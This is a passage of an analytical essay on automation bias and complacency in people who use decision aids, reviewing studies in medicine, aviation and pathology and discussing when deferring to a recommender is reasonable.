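The memory test has a weakness, because a reading that exposes a fault in the aid is memorable and people who caught the error therefore had more reason to remember it. This may partly explain why only four of the 77 participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked, while those who followed it had poor recall. Someone who saw the low nitrogen flow and quickly dismissed it might also have forgotten it, or remembered the value that the diagnosis implied, much as the pilots "remembered"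 cues that had not been there. Manzey and colleagues reduced this risk by questioning participants immediately. The timing from the first experiment also supports their interpretation, although it might not reveal a very quick dismissal. Looking without seeing is the best explanation of these errors, but the direct evidence for it comes from four people.

If the explanation is right, most of these participants failed at the first step, because they never became aware of the fact that contradicted the aid. Six of the 11 in the second experiment had not opened all the readings, and four had opened them without noticing what they showed. Only the remaining participant could have failed at a later step. He may not have regarded the readings as a reason to reject the diagnosis, or may have recognised the reason and not acted on it. He may also have thought the aid was more likely to be right than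 he was.

When people open the contrary evidence without attending to it and then follow the aid, their error is closer to weak automation bias than to strong. A click log alone would suggest strong automation bias, because it would show that they opened the evidence but not whether they attended to it.

In Warmke's example, a metal shield blocked the passer-by's view. These participants missed a fact that they had themselves brought up on the screen to check the diagnosis, so it is hard to treat their ignorance as separate from their responsiveness to reasons.

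Still, a single failed check can't show that a person's way of checking had stopped responding to evidence altogether. Nobody in either experiment received more than two wrong diagnoses, and the readings always clearly contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues did not vary how far the readings departed from normal, so we don't know whether the people who missed a low nitrogen flow would have noticed a flow of zero. The students who used the aid in the first experiment did keep their diagnostic skill. When the researchers took the aid away at the end, these students identified faults at least as accurately as they had before.

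### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists reading a mammogram already have the evidence against a wrong suggestion in front of them. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, a supposed AI product suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better but still got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

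These very large differences show that a wrong suggestion can mislead even people who know how to read the image. But the category a radiologist marks on a form can't show whether she overlooked an abnormality or noticed it and deferred to the software. Reading a mammogram takes more judgement than reading a gauge, so a radiologist can more easily talk herself out of what she sees.

The comparison may also overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. It sets readings with wrong suggestions against readings with correct ones, which presumably helped, so part of the fall is the loss of that help. Measuring the harm requires a baseline with no suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with such a baseline, in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

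### Physicians and language models

More recent studies test advice from large language models, which can supply a whole diagnosis with an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, includes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. The review concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

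Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and half of the estimates they saw were wrong. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored about 90% either way.

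All the evidence was in a short written report, so the junior residents are less likely to have overlooked it than someone searching an image. Their median confidence in the AI estimate, on a five-point scale, was 4 when it was correct and 3 when it was wrong, which also suggests that they noticed something. Some of them may have doubted an estimate and followed it anyway, but these are medians for the whole group, so the doubts and the errors may have occurred in different cases.

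The residents chose both a BI-RADS category and a next step, but these choices don't clearly separate recognising a reason from acting on it. As Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge, the study measured accuracy and not the reasoning behind each decision. They suggest that trainees who describe a lesion correctly can still make the wrong decision about it under the influence of the AI. That may happen in individual cases, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. When the patient had cancer and the estimate was wrong, junior residents chose the right category in only 16% of cases and the right next step in 48%. If they had mainly failed to act on what they recognised, they should have done better on the categories than on the next steps.

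*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on the screen and some without. The wrong suggestions were the assistant's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers. Pinilla works for the company that makes the assistant.

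In the consultations without help, the assistant still generated suggestions but the physicians couldn't see them, so the researchers could count how often physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. The physicians' leading diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 55.8% of cases when they could see it, compared with 38.8% when they couldn't. This difference is in the direction expected from automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped, raising the share of consultations in which the physicians' list of up to three diagnoses included a correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%.

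If the researchers had counted only matches with visible suggestions, more than half of the physicians' leading diagnoses in these cases would have looked like deference to the software. Yet most of that agreement would probably have occurred without the software's influence. The same caution applies to Dratsch and colleagues and to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, who had no comparable measure of the errors people would have made unaided. It is much less of a concern for Lyell and colleagues or Manzey and colleagues, because hardly anyone made the relevant error without the machine.

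The consultations also show how hard it can be to tell what evidence was available. The researchers chose difficult cases and did not allow laboratory tests or imaging, and the physicians learned only what they asked about. Even a competent physician may have found no evidence against some of the wrong suggestions, so following those suggestions would not count as automation bias.

### Simulated systems and artificial error rates

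Many of these studies used recommenders that were wrong far more often than a useful product should be. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in the prescribing experiment, about half of the alerts were false. Researchers plant this many errors because with fewer, they would need a huge number of cases to observe enough mistakes.

We can't infer from these results how much harm such systems do in practice, because the error rates are high. Suppose a system is wrong in 300 of every 1,000 cases and people follow half of its errors, making 150 bad decisions. If a better system is wrong in only 10 cases and people follow eight of its errors, they catch a smaller share of errors but make only eight bad decisions. The share of errors that operators catch is a better measure of their receptiveness to reasons than the total harm.

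That share may depend on the error rate, so it could be quite different outside the laboratory. Lyell and colleagues point out that people rely more heavily on highly accurate automation, which makes them worse at noticing when it fails. If so, experiments with unreliable systems could underestimate how often people follow a rare error. Manzey and colleagues used a more realistic pattern in their first experiment, with one failure after 18 successes, but they note that participants had only a few hours in the laboratory to develop habits that form over months or years at work.

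The students also had little at stake. Lyell and colleagues asked them to take as much care as they would with a real patient, but mistakes had no consequences, and the reward for taking part was a certificate and two cinema vouchers. This is a particular problem for a theory that assesses the mechanism behind a decision, because a student who clicks through an exercise may be using a different mechanism from the one she would use on a ward. If so, her errors show little about how she would respond to reasons there.

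There is some evidence that commission errors also occur outside the laboratory, with real patients. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. They could have found contrary evidence by reading the tracings. But again, we can't tell from a clinician's acceptance of the diagnosis whether they had studied the tracing.

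*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers took this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. However, they compared the notes as a whole and did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong. Physicians who think for themselves in most consultations could still follow a bad suggestion.

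## Omission errors and complacency: relying on a system's silence

In the experiments on commission errors, people followed the machine when it displayed something wrong. A machine can also mislead people by displaying nothing. Someone who expects an alert for every problem will take silence to mean that there is no problem, and so treat it as a recommendation to carry on.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, use two terms from Meyer's work on warning systems. An operator who acts on a warning shows compliance. An operator who does nothing because the system indicates that all is well, and not by coincidence, shows reliance.

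A recommendation also gives the operator something to accept or reject at a particular moment, which silence often doesn't. A radiologist has to report on every scan, including those the software leaves unmarked, but a pilot may cruise for hours without ever deciding that the autopilot is still working.

### What a missing alert is worth

A system's silence is often good evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every 1,000 scans show a cancer, and that the software marks nine of those ten along with 99 of the 990 healthy scans. Of the 892 unmarked scans, one shows a cancer, so the absence of a mark cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 892. If the software caught only a third of cancers, the risk on an unmarked scan would be about 1 in 130, not much lower than the original 1 in 100. An unmarked scan looks the same in both cases, so a radiologist has to know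 the software's record to judge how much the absence of a mark lowers the risk.

She also has to know what the software was set to find. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four AI models 64 written radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as free air under the diaphragm. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the model.

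The models could identify these findings, so they left them out because of the instruction. The size of the effect varied a lot, and one flagship model kept reporting urgent findings despite narrow instructions. Shin didn't test how doctors respond to such omissions. But a doctor who took a clean nodule report as reassurance about the rest of the chest would be relying on a check the model may not have made.

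### Omission errors, complacency and ordinary lapses

An omission error is an outcome and complacency is a way of monitoring, so either can occur without the other. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows a different altitude from the flight plan. If she rarely looked at the altimeter because the autopilot had always held its altitude, she was complacent, and she was just as complacent on earlier flights when the altitude didn't drift and she made no error. Another pilot might check the altimeter as often as she should and still notice a drift late because it began just after a check.

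People also miss things when no machine has reassured them. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized gorilla added to the image. Many had looked straight at it. As with commission errors, researchers therefore need a baseline measured without the system.

Romeo and Conti (2025) use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably in their review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, though they report that researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct. That is reasonable for a survey of the field, but we can learn much less about an operator's receptivity from a count of her errors than from a record of how she monitored the system.

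### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a system's failures. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

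For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

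The single-task result suggests that the failures were easy enough to see, and that people missed them because they were also steering and managing fuel. People did better when the routine's reliability alternated, which suggests that they can adjust how closely they monitor in response to reasons. They apparently kept watching the routine, whose repeated drops in reliability gave them a reason to do so.

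However, the constant routine was a poor one for some participants, who had more failures to catch than anyone else. If people had simply matched their attention to the risk, these participants would have been the most watchful. They may have responded more to changes in reliability than to its level. Parasuraman and colleagues also measured which failures people detected, not where they looked.

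### Experienced pilots

Professional pilots make omission errors too. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, the most experienced radiologists were the least likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but experience might help people reject a bad recommendation while also making them more comfortable with a system's silence. A pilot with thousands of hours has had many uneventful flights, and on nearly all of them she was right to assume that no alert meant no problem.

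Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and their attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. So we can't tell whether feeling accountable made pilots check more or whether careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

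### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks areas of a mammogram that may show signs of cancer. The marks point out features a human reader might overlook, but the reader still has to interpret them. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when CAD misses a cancer, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places.

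Alberdi and colleagues showed 20 experienced readers 60 sets of mammograms with the output of a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool. Thirty sets showed a cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of them. The readers had all taken part in an earlier trial in which CAD missed only about 30% of cancers. The researchers made the new set look as similar as possible to the old ones, because readers who realised that CAD was doing worse might have changed how they used it. The readers therefore had good reason to trust CAD's silence more than it deserved on these cases.

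On average, the readers using CAD recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, and they did especially badly on the cancers that CAD had missed. Those cancers could simply have been hard to see, so Alberdi and colleagues showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers caught significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for the ones CAD had missed.

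This is fairly good evidence that CAD's output led readers to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. But the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The group without CAD may have been generally more willing to recall patients. That would have helped most with subtle cancers, which are probably the ones CAD tends to miss. A difference in qualifications is a less likely explanation, since the group with CAD included 12 radiologists and the other group only six.

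The readers who missed these cancers were not necessarily complacent. The instructions were to study the films in the normal way before looking at CAD's output, and readers who did so had already examined the evidence when they found no mark on it. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues describe three ways in which CAD could still lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- She searches less thoroughly, and never sees the suspicious feature.
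- She sees a borderline feature that she would normally have acted on, but waits for a mark before treating it as serious.
- She decides to recall the patient, finds that CAD has marked nothing, and changes her mind, although the procedure forbids this.

These closely match the points where Warmke thinks a situation can cut someone off from a reason, and only the first is a failure to look.

Other things besides trust in CAD's silence can make a reader search less thoroughly. In an earlier evaluation, CAD placed about two marks per case on average, most of them false alarms. Radiologists like to work out why each mark is there, which takes time and concentration they could have spent on the rest of the image. A reader who misses a cancer this way may thoroughly distrust CAD. Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD could affect readers' errors even when readers mistrusted it. Her error would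 be an effect of the software but not automation bias, because she didn't use CAD's silence as a substitute for checking.

### The attentional account

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their limited attention. An operator who trusts an automated system may, deliberately or without realising it, give less attention to the system and more to everything else. Complacency and automation bias overlap because the same shift of attention can make her slower to notice a failure and leave her to decide without evidence that contradicts the system.

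The account fits the 1993 experiments, in which the problem disappeared when people had only one task. It also fits Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, in which some participants opened the right readings but couldn't report what they showed, since people can look at something without paying attention to it.

The attention explanation fits mammography less well. A reader studying an image has no competing manual task, but CAD still seems to affect what she finds. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, say that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. Attention could still explain the errors if the marks draw it away from the rest of the image. But a reader who sees a suspicious feature and then reverses her decision because CAD left it unmarked has attended to the evidence, so her error has more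 to do with how she weighs it.

### When the operator never looked

If a pilot never looked at the altimeter, she was not aware of the reason to correct her altitude. On Warmke's view of unnoticed facts, her failure to act would not be evidence about her capacity to respond to reasons.

But much of a monitor's job is deciding where to look. As with the radiologist who leaves an image unopened, the process we assess should include whatever directs the monitor's attention, even if that is mostly habit. Her habit of looking may be receptive to reasons if, for example, a jolt of turbulence would have made her check the altimeter.

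Some evidence suggests that people's habits of looking do respond in this way. Besides the results with alternating reliability, people in Manzey and colleagues' second spacecraft experiment were less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail in that session. The numbers are small, but a single failure seems to have given people a reason to look more carefully.

Some people may notice a problem only when a system alerts them to it. A pilot like this would respond well to every problem the system flagged but to none that it missed, a blind spot much like Tony's.

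A failure that shows no outward sign until someone checks is a hard case for either view. The operator's only reason to check is then that the system sometimes misses things. That reason is just as strong when the system is working perfectly, so it supports checking every so often but not at any particular moment. We therefore have to ask whether the operator checked often enough.

### How often to check a reliable system

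Checking uses up time and attention, so a sensible operator doesn't check constantly. Suppose she checks a gauge every T hours. Let c be the cost of a check, f the number of faults per hour that the system fails to announce, and h the harm done for each hour that a fault goes unnoticed. On average, a fault will wait half the interval before she finds it, so the total cost per hour is:

c/T + f × h × T/2

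This is lowest when T is the square root of 2c/(f × h). In an invented example, a check takes one minute of work, an unannounced fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and each hour of an unnoticed fault does as much harm as losing 500 minutes of work.

| Hours between checks | Cost of checking (minutes per hour) | Expected harm from faults (minutes per hour) | Total | Faults found within 30 minutes |
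|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 | 6% |

The best the operator can do is check the gauge every two hours. If researchers counted a fault as missed whenever she took more than half an hour to find it, she would miss three out of four while monitoring the gauge exactly as she should. So even a long series of missed failures does not by itself prove complacency. To prove complacency, researchers need a record of how often she looked and a defensible estimate of how often she should have.

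By the same formula, if the system became four times as reliable, the best interval between checks would only double, from two hours to four. An operator who hardly ever checks a system because it is reliable is therefore probably under-sampling, unless the possible harm is small.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, and operators can learn little about how often a rare fault occurs from months of uneventful operation. Mosier and colleagues' experienced pilots may have underestimated the risk, or they may have estimated it well and checked about as often as was worthwhile in ordinary flying. In either case, they would look equally careless in a simulator session with several planted failures.

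The word "complacency" can be unfair to operators. The 2009 paper by Alberdi and colleagues reports Moray's objection that it blames them when the problem is often the tool's design. Wickens and Dixon argue that some operators know a system is unreliable and depend on it anyway, to save their attention for other tasks. An operator who makes that choice is responding to reasons, although she may have misjudged how strong they are.

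An operator can also check at a sensible rate without being very receptive to reasons. Someone who checks every two hours, and would keep to that schedule even if the room smelled of burning, is barely receptive. A colleague who would go straight to the gauge if she smelled burning is more receptive, even if she otherwise checks only twice a day, which is too seldom.

### When not looking is negligent

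*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) examines how the law would treat an operator who trusted a weapon system too much. In one version of its main example, a drone correctly identifies a military target but fails to detect civilians nearby, so its calculation of the expected harm leaves them out. No warning appears, and the operator lets the attack go ahead without looking for other signs of civilians. The attack kills many of them.

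Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, this would probably not be a war crime. The relevant offence requires the attacker to have judged that the harm to civilians would be excessive, and an operator who didn't know about the civilians made no such judgement. An honest mistake protects her even if it was unreasonable. Coco thinks a charge of recklessness would usually fail as well, because recklessness normally requires the person to have foreseen the risk.

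Negligence is different, because a person can be negligent about a risk that never crossed her mind. In English criminal law, as Coco describes it, people are negligent if they take an unjustifiable risk and so fall below the standard expected of a reasonable person in the circumstances. The US Model Penal Code sets a higher bar, requiring a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Excessive trust in a machine is no defence if that trust itself fell below the standard. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even strict liability, for crimes committed with automated weapons, perhaps with lower sentences than for intentional crimes.

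Jovchevski and colleagues associate negligence with weak automation bias in general, since the operator fails to consult evidence she could have consulted. This is too broad if it covers every case in which an operator relies on a system's silence without checking. An operator who checks a reliable system as often as its risks warrant will sometimes rely on a silence that turns out to be wrong, and a reasonable person in her place would have done the same. She is negligent if she checked much less often than that, or if she ignored a particular sign that something was wrong. How often she should check also depends on the stakes. The harm from missing civilians near a target is so great that a reasonable operator would look for them before nearly every attack, if she had the time and the means. If her employer gave her neither, she is hard to blame for not looking.

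The legal test can also give a different answer from Fischer and Ravizza's theory. A court would compare the operator with a reasonable person, whereas the theory looks at the process she herself used. Suppose that years of quiet monitoring have left an operator unable to keep her attention on the screen, so that no sign short of an alarm would make her look. A court could still find her negligent, because a reasonable operator would have looked. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, she would lack guidance control over the omission itself, so anyone holding her responsible would have to point to something earlier, such as a decision to keep working after she noticed her attention was failing.

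## When deferring to a recommender is itself a response to reasons

A radiologist who sees spiculated edges on a nodule may still have a good reason to accept the software's label of "benign". Perhaps she knows that the software has been right more often than she has on scans like this one. We don't usually say that people who rely on pharmacists or structural engineers in much the same way have stopped responding to reasons. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, discharging the patient was still an error, but the process behind that decision may have been sensible.

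### How a judgement can replace the reasons behind it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when it makes sense to follow someone else's judgement instead of your own, focusing mainly on authorities that issue directives. He held that a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive it, and that it then replaces those reasons in their thinking. Suppose two business partners ask an arbitrator to divide their assets. The arbitrator considers what each contributed and awards 60% to one of them. If the other then weighs the award against his own view of the contributions, he counts the contributions twice, and there was little point in going to arbitration. Raz thought authority is normally justified when people would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by acting on their own assessment.

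Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, summarises how she extends this account from action to belief. If I take someone as an authority, the fact that they believe something is a reason for me to believe it, and this reason "replaces my other reasons". I am justified in doing so if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. The decision to defer therefore still depends on my own judgement about them.

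The case for replacing your own reasons with an expert's opinion, rather than adding the opinion to them, is clearest when the expert has already used everything you know. Grundmann notes in *Preemptive Authority* that this is typical when laypeople consult experts. A radiologist is more likely to know something the software has not used. If the software has already taken the spiculated edges into account, a radiologist who weighs them against its label may be counting them twice. But if it analysed only the image, she has no reason to ignore the smoking history in the patient's notes.

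### Obvious mistakes

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that this view of authority leaves people defenceless against an expert's worst mistakes. Suppose your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. You would normally conclude that something had gone wrong with the doctor. But on this view her judgement replaces your own reasons, including your reasons for thinking the advice absurd, so it seems you can't use them. Lackey thinks we should instead give expert opinion a lot of weight but still weigh it against everything else we know. She argues further against replacement in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*.

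Replacement also has odd results when the person and the recommender agree, as Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). If a radiologist judges a nodule benign for good reasons and the software gives the same result, she would have to drop those reasons and believe the nodule is benign because of the software's output.

Grundmann replies to Lackey that an expert's judgement replaces only the reasons that belong to the expert's domain. You can still rely on reasons that need no medical knowledge, such as the arithmetic showing that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one every second. Where you have only domain-specific reasons, he thinks you should accept even a judgement that strikes you as plainly false. For example, a student in an introductory logic course who is certain that an argument is invalid should believe his instructor if she tells him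 it is valid.

This reply doesn't help the radiologist much, because nearly everything she could hold against the label belongs to the software's domain. If she had to set all of it aside, she could not catch the errors she is there to catch. But Grundmann also counts someone as an expert relative to you only if they judge more reliably than you do in that domain. Software that reads most scans better than the radiologist, but reads unusual ones worse, would therefore be an expert relative to her only on the ordinary scans. She should let its label replace her own reading on those and rely on herself for the rest, if she can tell them apart.

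### How much deference pays

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans are atypical. The software reads 95% of the typical scans and 60% of the atypical ones correctly, while the radiologist reads 80% of the typical scans and 85% of the atypical ones correctly. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the decision to defer can matter.

| Policy | Correct on 900 typical scans | Correct on 100 atypical scans | Correct overall |
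|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 720 | 85 | 80.5% |
| Always defer | 855 | 60 | 91.5% |
| Defer except on atypical scans | 855 | 85 | 94.0% |

A radiologist who insists on her own judgement gets 110 more scans wrong than one who simply accepts every label. Selective deference is better still, but the extra gain depends on her recognising the atypical scans. Let s be the share of atypical scans that she recognises, and q the share of typical scans that she mistakes for atypical. If her accuracy on each kind of scan stays the same, the percentage she gets right is:

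91.5 + 2.5s − 13.5q

False alarms matter a lot because typical scans are so common. If she recognises 80% of atypical scans and misclassifies 10% of typical ones, she gets about 92.2% right, slightly better than always deferring. If she misclassifies 20% of typical scans, she gets 90.8% right and would do better to accept every label. Even if she never missed an atypical scan, she would do worse than always deferring if she misclassified more than about 18.5% of the typical ones.

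Unless she can tell which scans are atypical, her disagreement with the software is not a sufficient reason to overrule it. If there are only two possible answers, and her errors are independent of the software's within each kind of scan, they will disagree on 250 of the 1,000 scans. The software will be right on 180 of those, and she will be right on the other 70.

If she always defers, she will abandon 70 correct judgements in every 1,000. Researchers call it a negative consultation when an operator changes a correct first judgement to match a wrong recommendation. She will also have 180 positive consultations, in which the software corrects her. Even with perfect selective deference, she would have 36 negative consultations, because the software is sometimes wrong about typical scans that she reads correctly. So even the best policy available to her can lead to negative consultations,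 although each one is a bad outcome.

### Reasons about the case and reasons about the system

An operator may have reasons about the case, such as spiculated edges, and reasons about the system, such as a report that the software often misses cancers in patients with scarred lungs. The operator can respond well to one kind and badly to the other.

A radiologist might accept every label because she has studied the software's record. If the hospital reported a run of missed cancers, or installed a scanner that the developers had never tested, she would go back to reading the scans herself. Her mechanism is a policy of deferring, and it varies with the evidence about the software in a way that Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer could easily understand. But while the policy is in force, nothing on the scan will change her decision. Like Tony, she decides in a way that can't register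 one type of reason.

How serious this is depends on whether the scan gives her enough reason to overrule the label. A slightly suspicious edge on a typical scan may not be enough when the software is much more reliable than she is. A mass that fills half the lung is certainly enough, because it is strong evidence of disease and also a reason to suspect that the software has broken down.

Many facts count as both kinds of reason. If the patient moved during the scan or has an unusual implant, the scan shows that the software is working outside the conditions where it does well. An operator who never looks at the scan can't find these facts, however closely she follows the software's published record. So to defer selectively, she still has to look at the scan, though she might mainly look for signs that it is unusual.

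Some evidence suggests that people respond to how well a system has performed. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* (Ortner and Velthuis, 2024), participants played rock–paper–scissors with advice from an algorithm. They often used the advice too little, particularly when it had been wrong early on, and relied on it more after early successes. They may have overreacted to a small sample of early rounds, but their reliance moved in the right direction.

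Others have failed to act on clear evidence about a system. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. An explanation of why the aid might err still increased their trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The operators followed the system's threat classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. If they had time to act on this, they neglected a very strong reason to doubt the system.

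### Rational deference and the loan officer

Jovchevski and colleagues define deference as treating another agent's judgement as more authoritative than your own "simply because it comes from that agent". They accept that deference can be rational, for instance when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they can't check. They object to it in strong automation bias, when the operator has already attended to the contrary evidence.

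A reviewer of their article doubted that strong automation bias exists. An operator who drops her own judgement may have had little confidence in it and good experience with the system, in which case deferring looks rational rather than biased. The only clear cases would be those in which she follows the system despite being confident that it is wrong, and the reviewer found it implausible that people do this. Confidence does affect how people use advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people are less likely to ask for advice when they are confident in their own abilities, and more likely to ask when they are confident in the adviser.

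Jovchevski and colleagues have two replies. The first is that overtrust means relying on a system more than its actual capabilities warrant. Low self-confidence may cause overtrust, but it has no bearing on whether the trust is excessive.

This is right about trust, but deciding when to defer also requires comparing the system with the operator. On the atypical scans above, the software is right 60% of the time. A radiologist who is right 85% of the time on those scans should overrule it, while a trainee who is right 50% of the time should follow it. Both could have an accurate view of the software. If the trainee's low confidence reflects her real ability, it helps make her deference reasonable.

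Their second reply is an example. A loan officer assesses a small-business applicant whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. He thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, but rates his confidence at only two out of four. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that people with gig-economy incomes are underrepresented in the system's training data. He defers to it anyway because, he says, it has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the decision proves wrong, we can call it biased despite his low confidence, because he had good reason to trust the system less in this case.

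The example does show that low confidence doesn't automatically excuse deference. The officer had a reason to doubt the system's label for this applicant, but he relied on the system's general record instead. He may not have seen that the gap in the data mattered here, or he may have seen it and gone along with the label anyway. Either way, his reasoning was flawed, and it would be just as flawed if the applicant later defaulted and the label turned out to be correct.

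But the example doesn't answer most of the sceptic's case. The officer can infer from the thin data that the system is less accurate on gig workers, but not that it is less accurate than he is. If it is right about 60% of them and he is right about 55%, he should still follow it. And many operators who change their minds have no such warning. To show strong automation bias, researchers need evidence both that the operator abandoned a correct judgement and that she had reason to trust the system less, or herself more, than she did.

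### Pathologists and tumour cells

A few experiments also record what people thought without the advice, which makes it possible to count negative consultations.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI system's estimates, about half of which were very accurate.

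In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold after being on the other side when they worked alone. The move corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore report an automation bias rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 negative consultations as cases of strong automation bias. That is doubtful, because the experts made their two estimates two weeks apart. The second time, they saw the image afresh with the AI's number beside it, perhaps without remembering their first estimate, so they were not giving up a correct answer they had just reached. Pathologists' estimates are also known to vary a lot on this task, so some would probably have crossed the threshold even without AI. No group repeated the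 task unaided to show how many.

The experts seem to have combined the AI's estimate with their own rather than deferring to it. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Suppose the true figure is 30%, an expert first estimates 30% and the AI estimates 10%. With those weights, her final estimate is about 21%, which is below the threshold and counts as a negative consultation even though she gave her own judgement more weight than the AI's.

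The weight also depended on how good the advice was. It was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's original estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that experts were responding to the evidence in each image, though part of the difference may be a statistical effect. If an expert's first estimate was badly off by chance, a second look would tend to bring her closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI, even if she ignored its number.

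Rosbach and colleagues recorded confidence on a five-point scale. The experts relied slightly less on the AI when they had been confident in their unaided estimate. Reliance, which was measured from 0 to 1 and averaged about 0.5, was about 0.12 lower at the top of the confidence scale than at the bottom. So low confidence probably explains only a little of their reliance. It could still explain more of the 38 negative consultations, since the analysis covered nearly all of the estimates, not just those 38.

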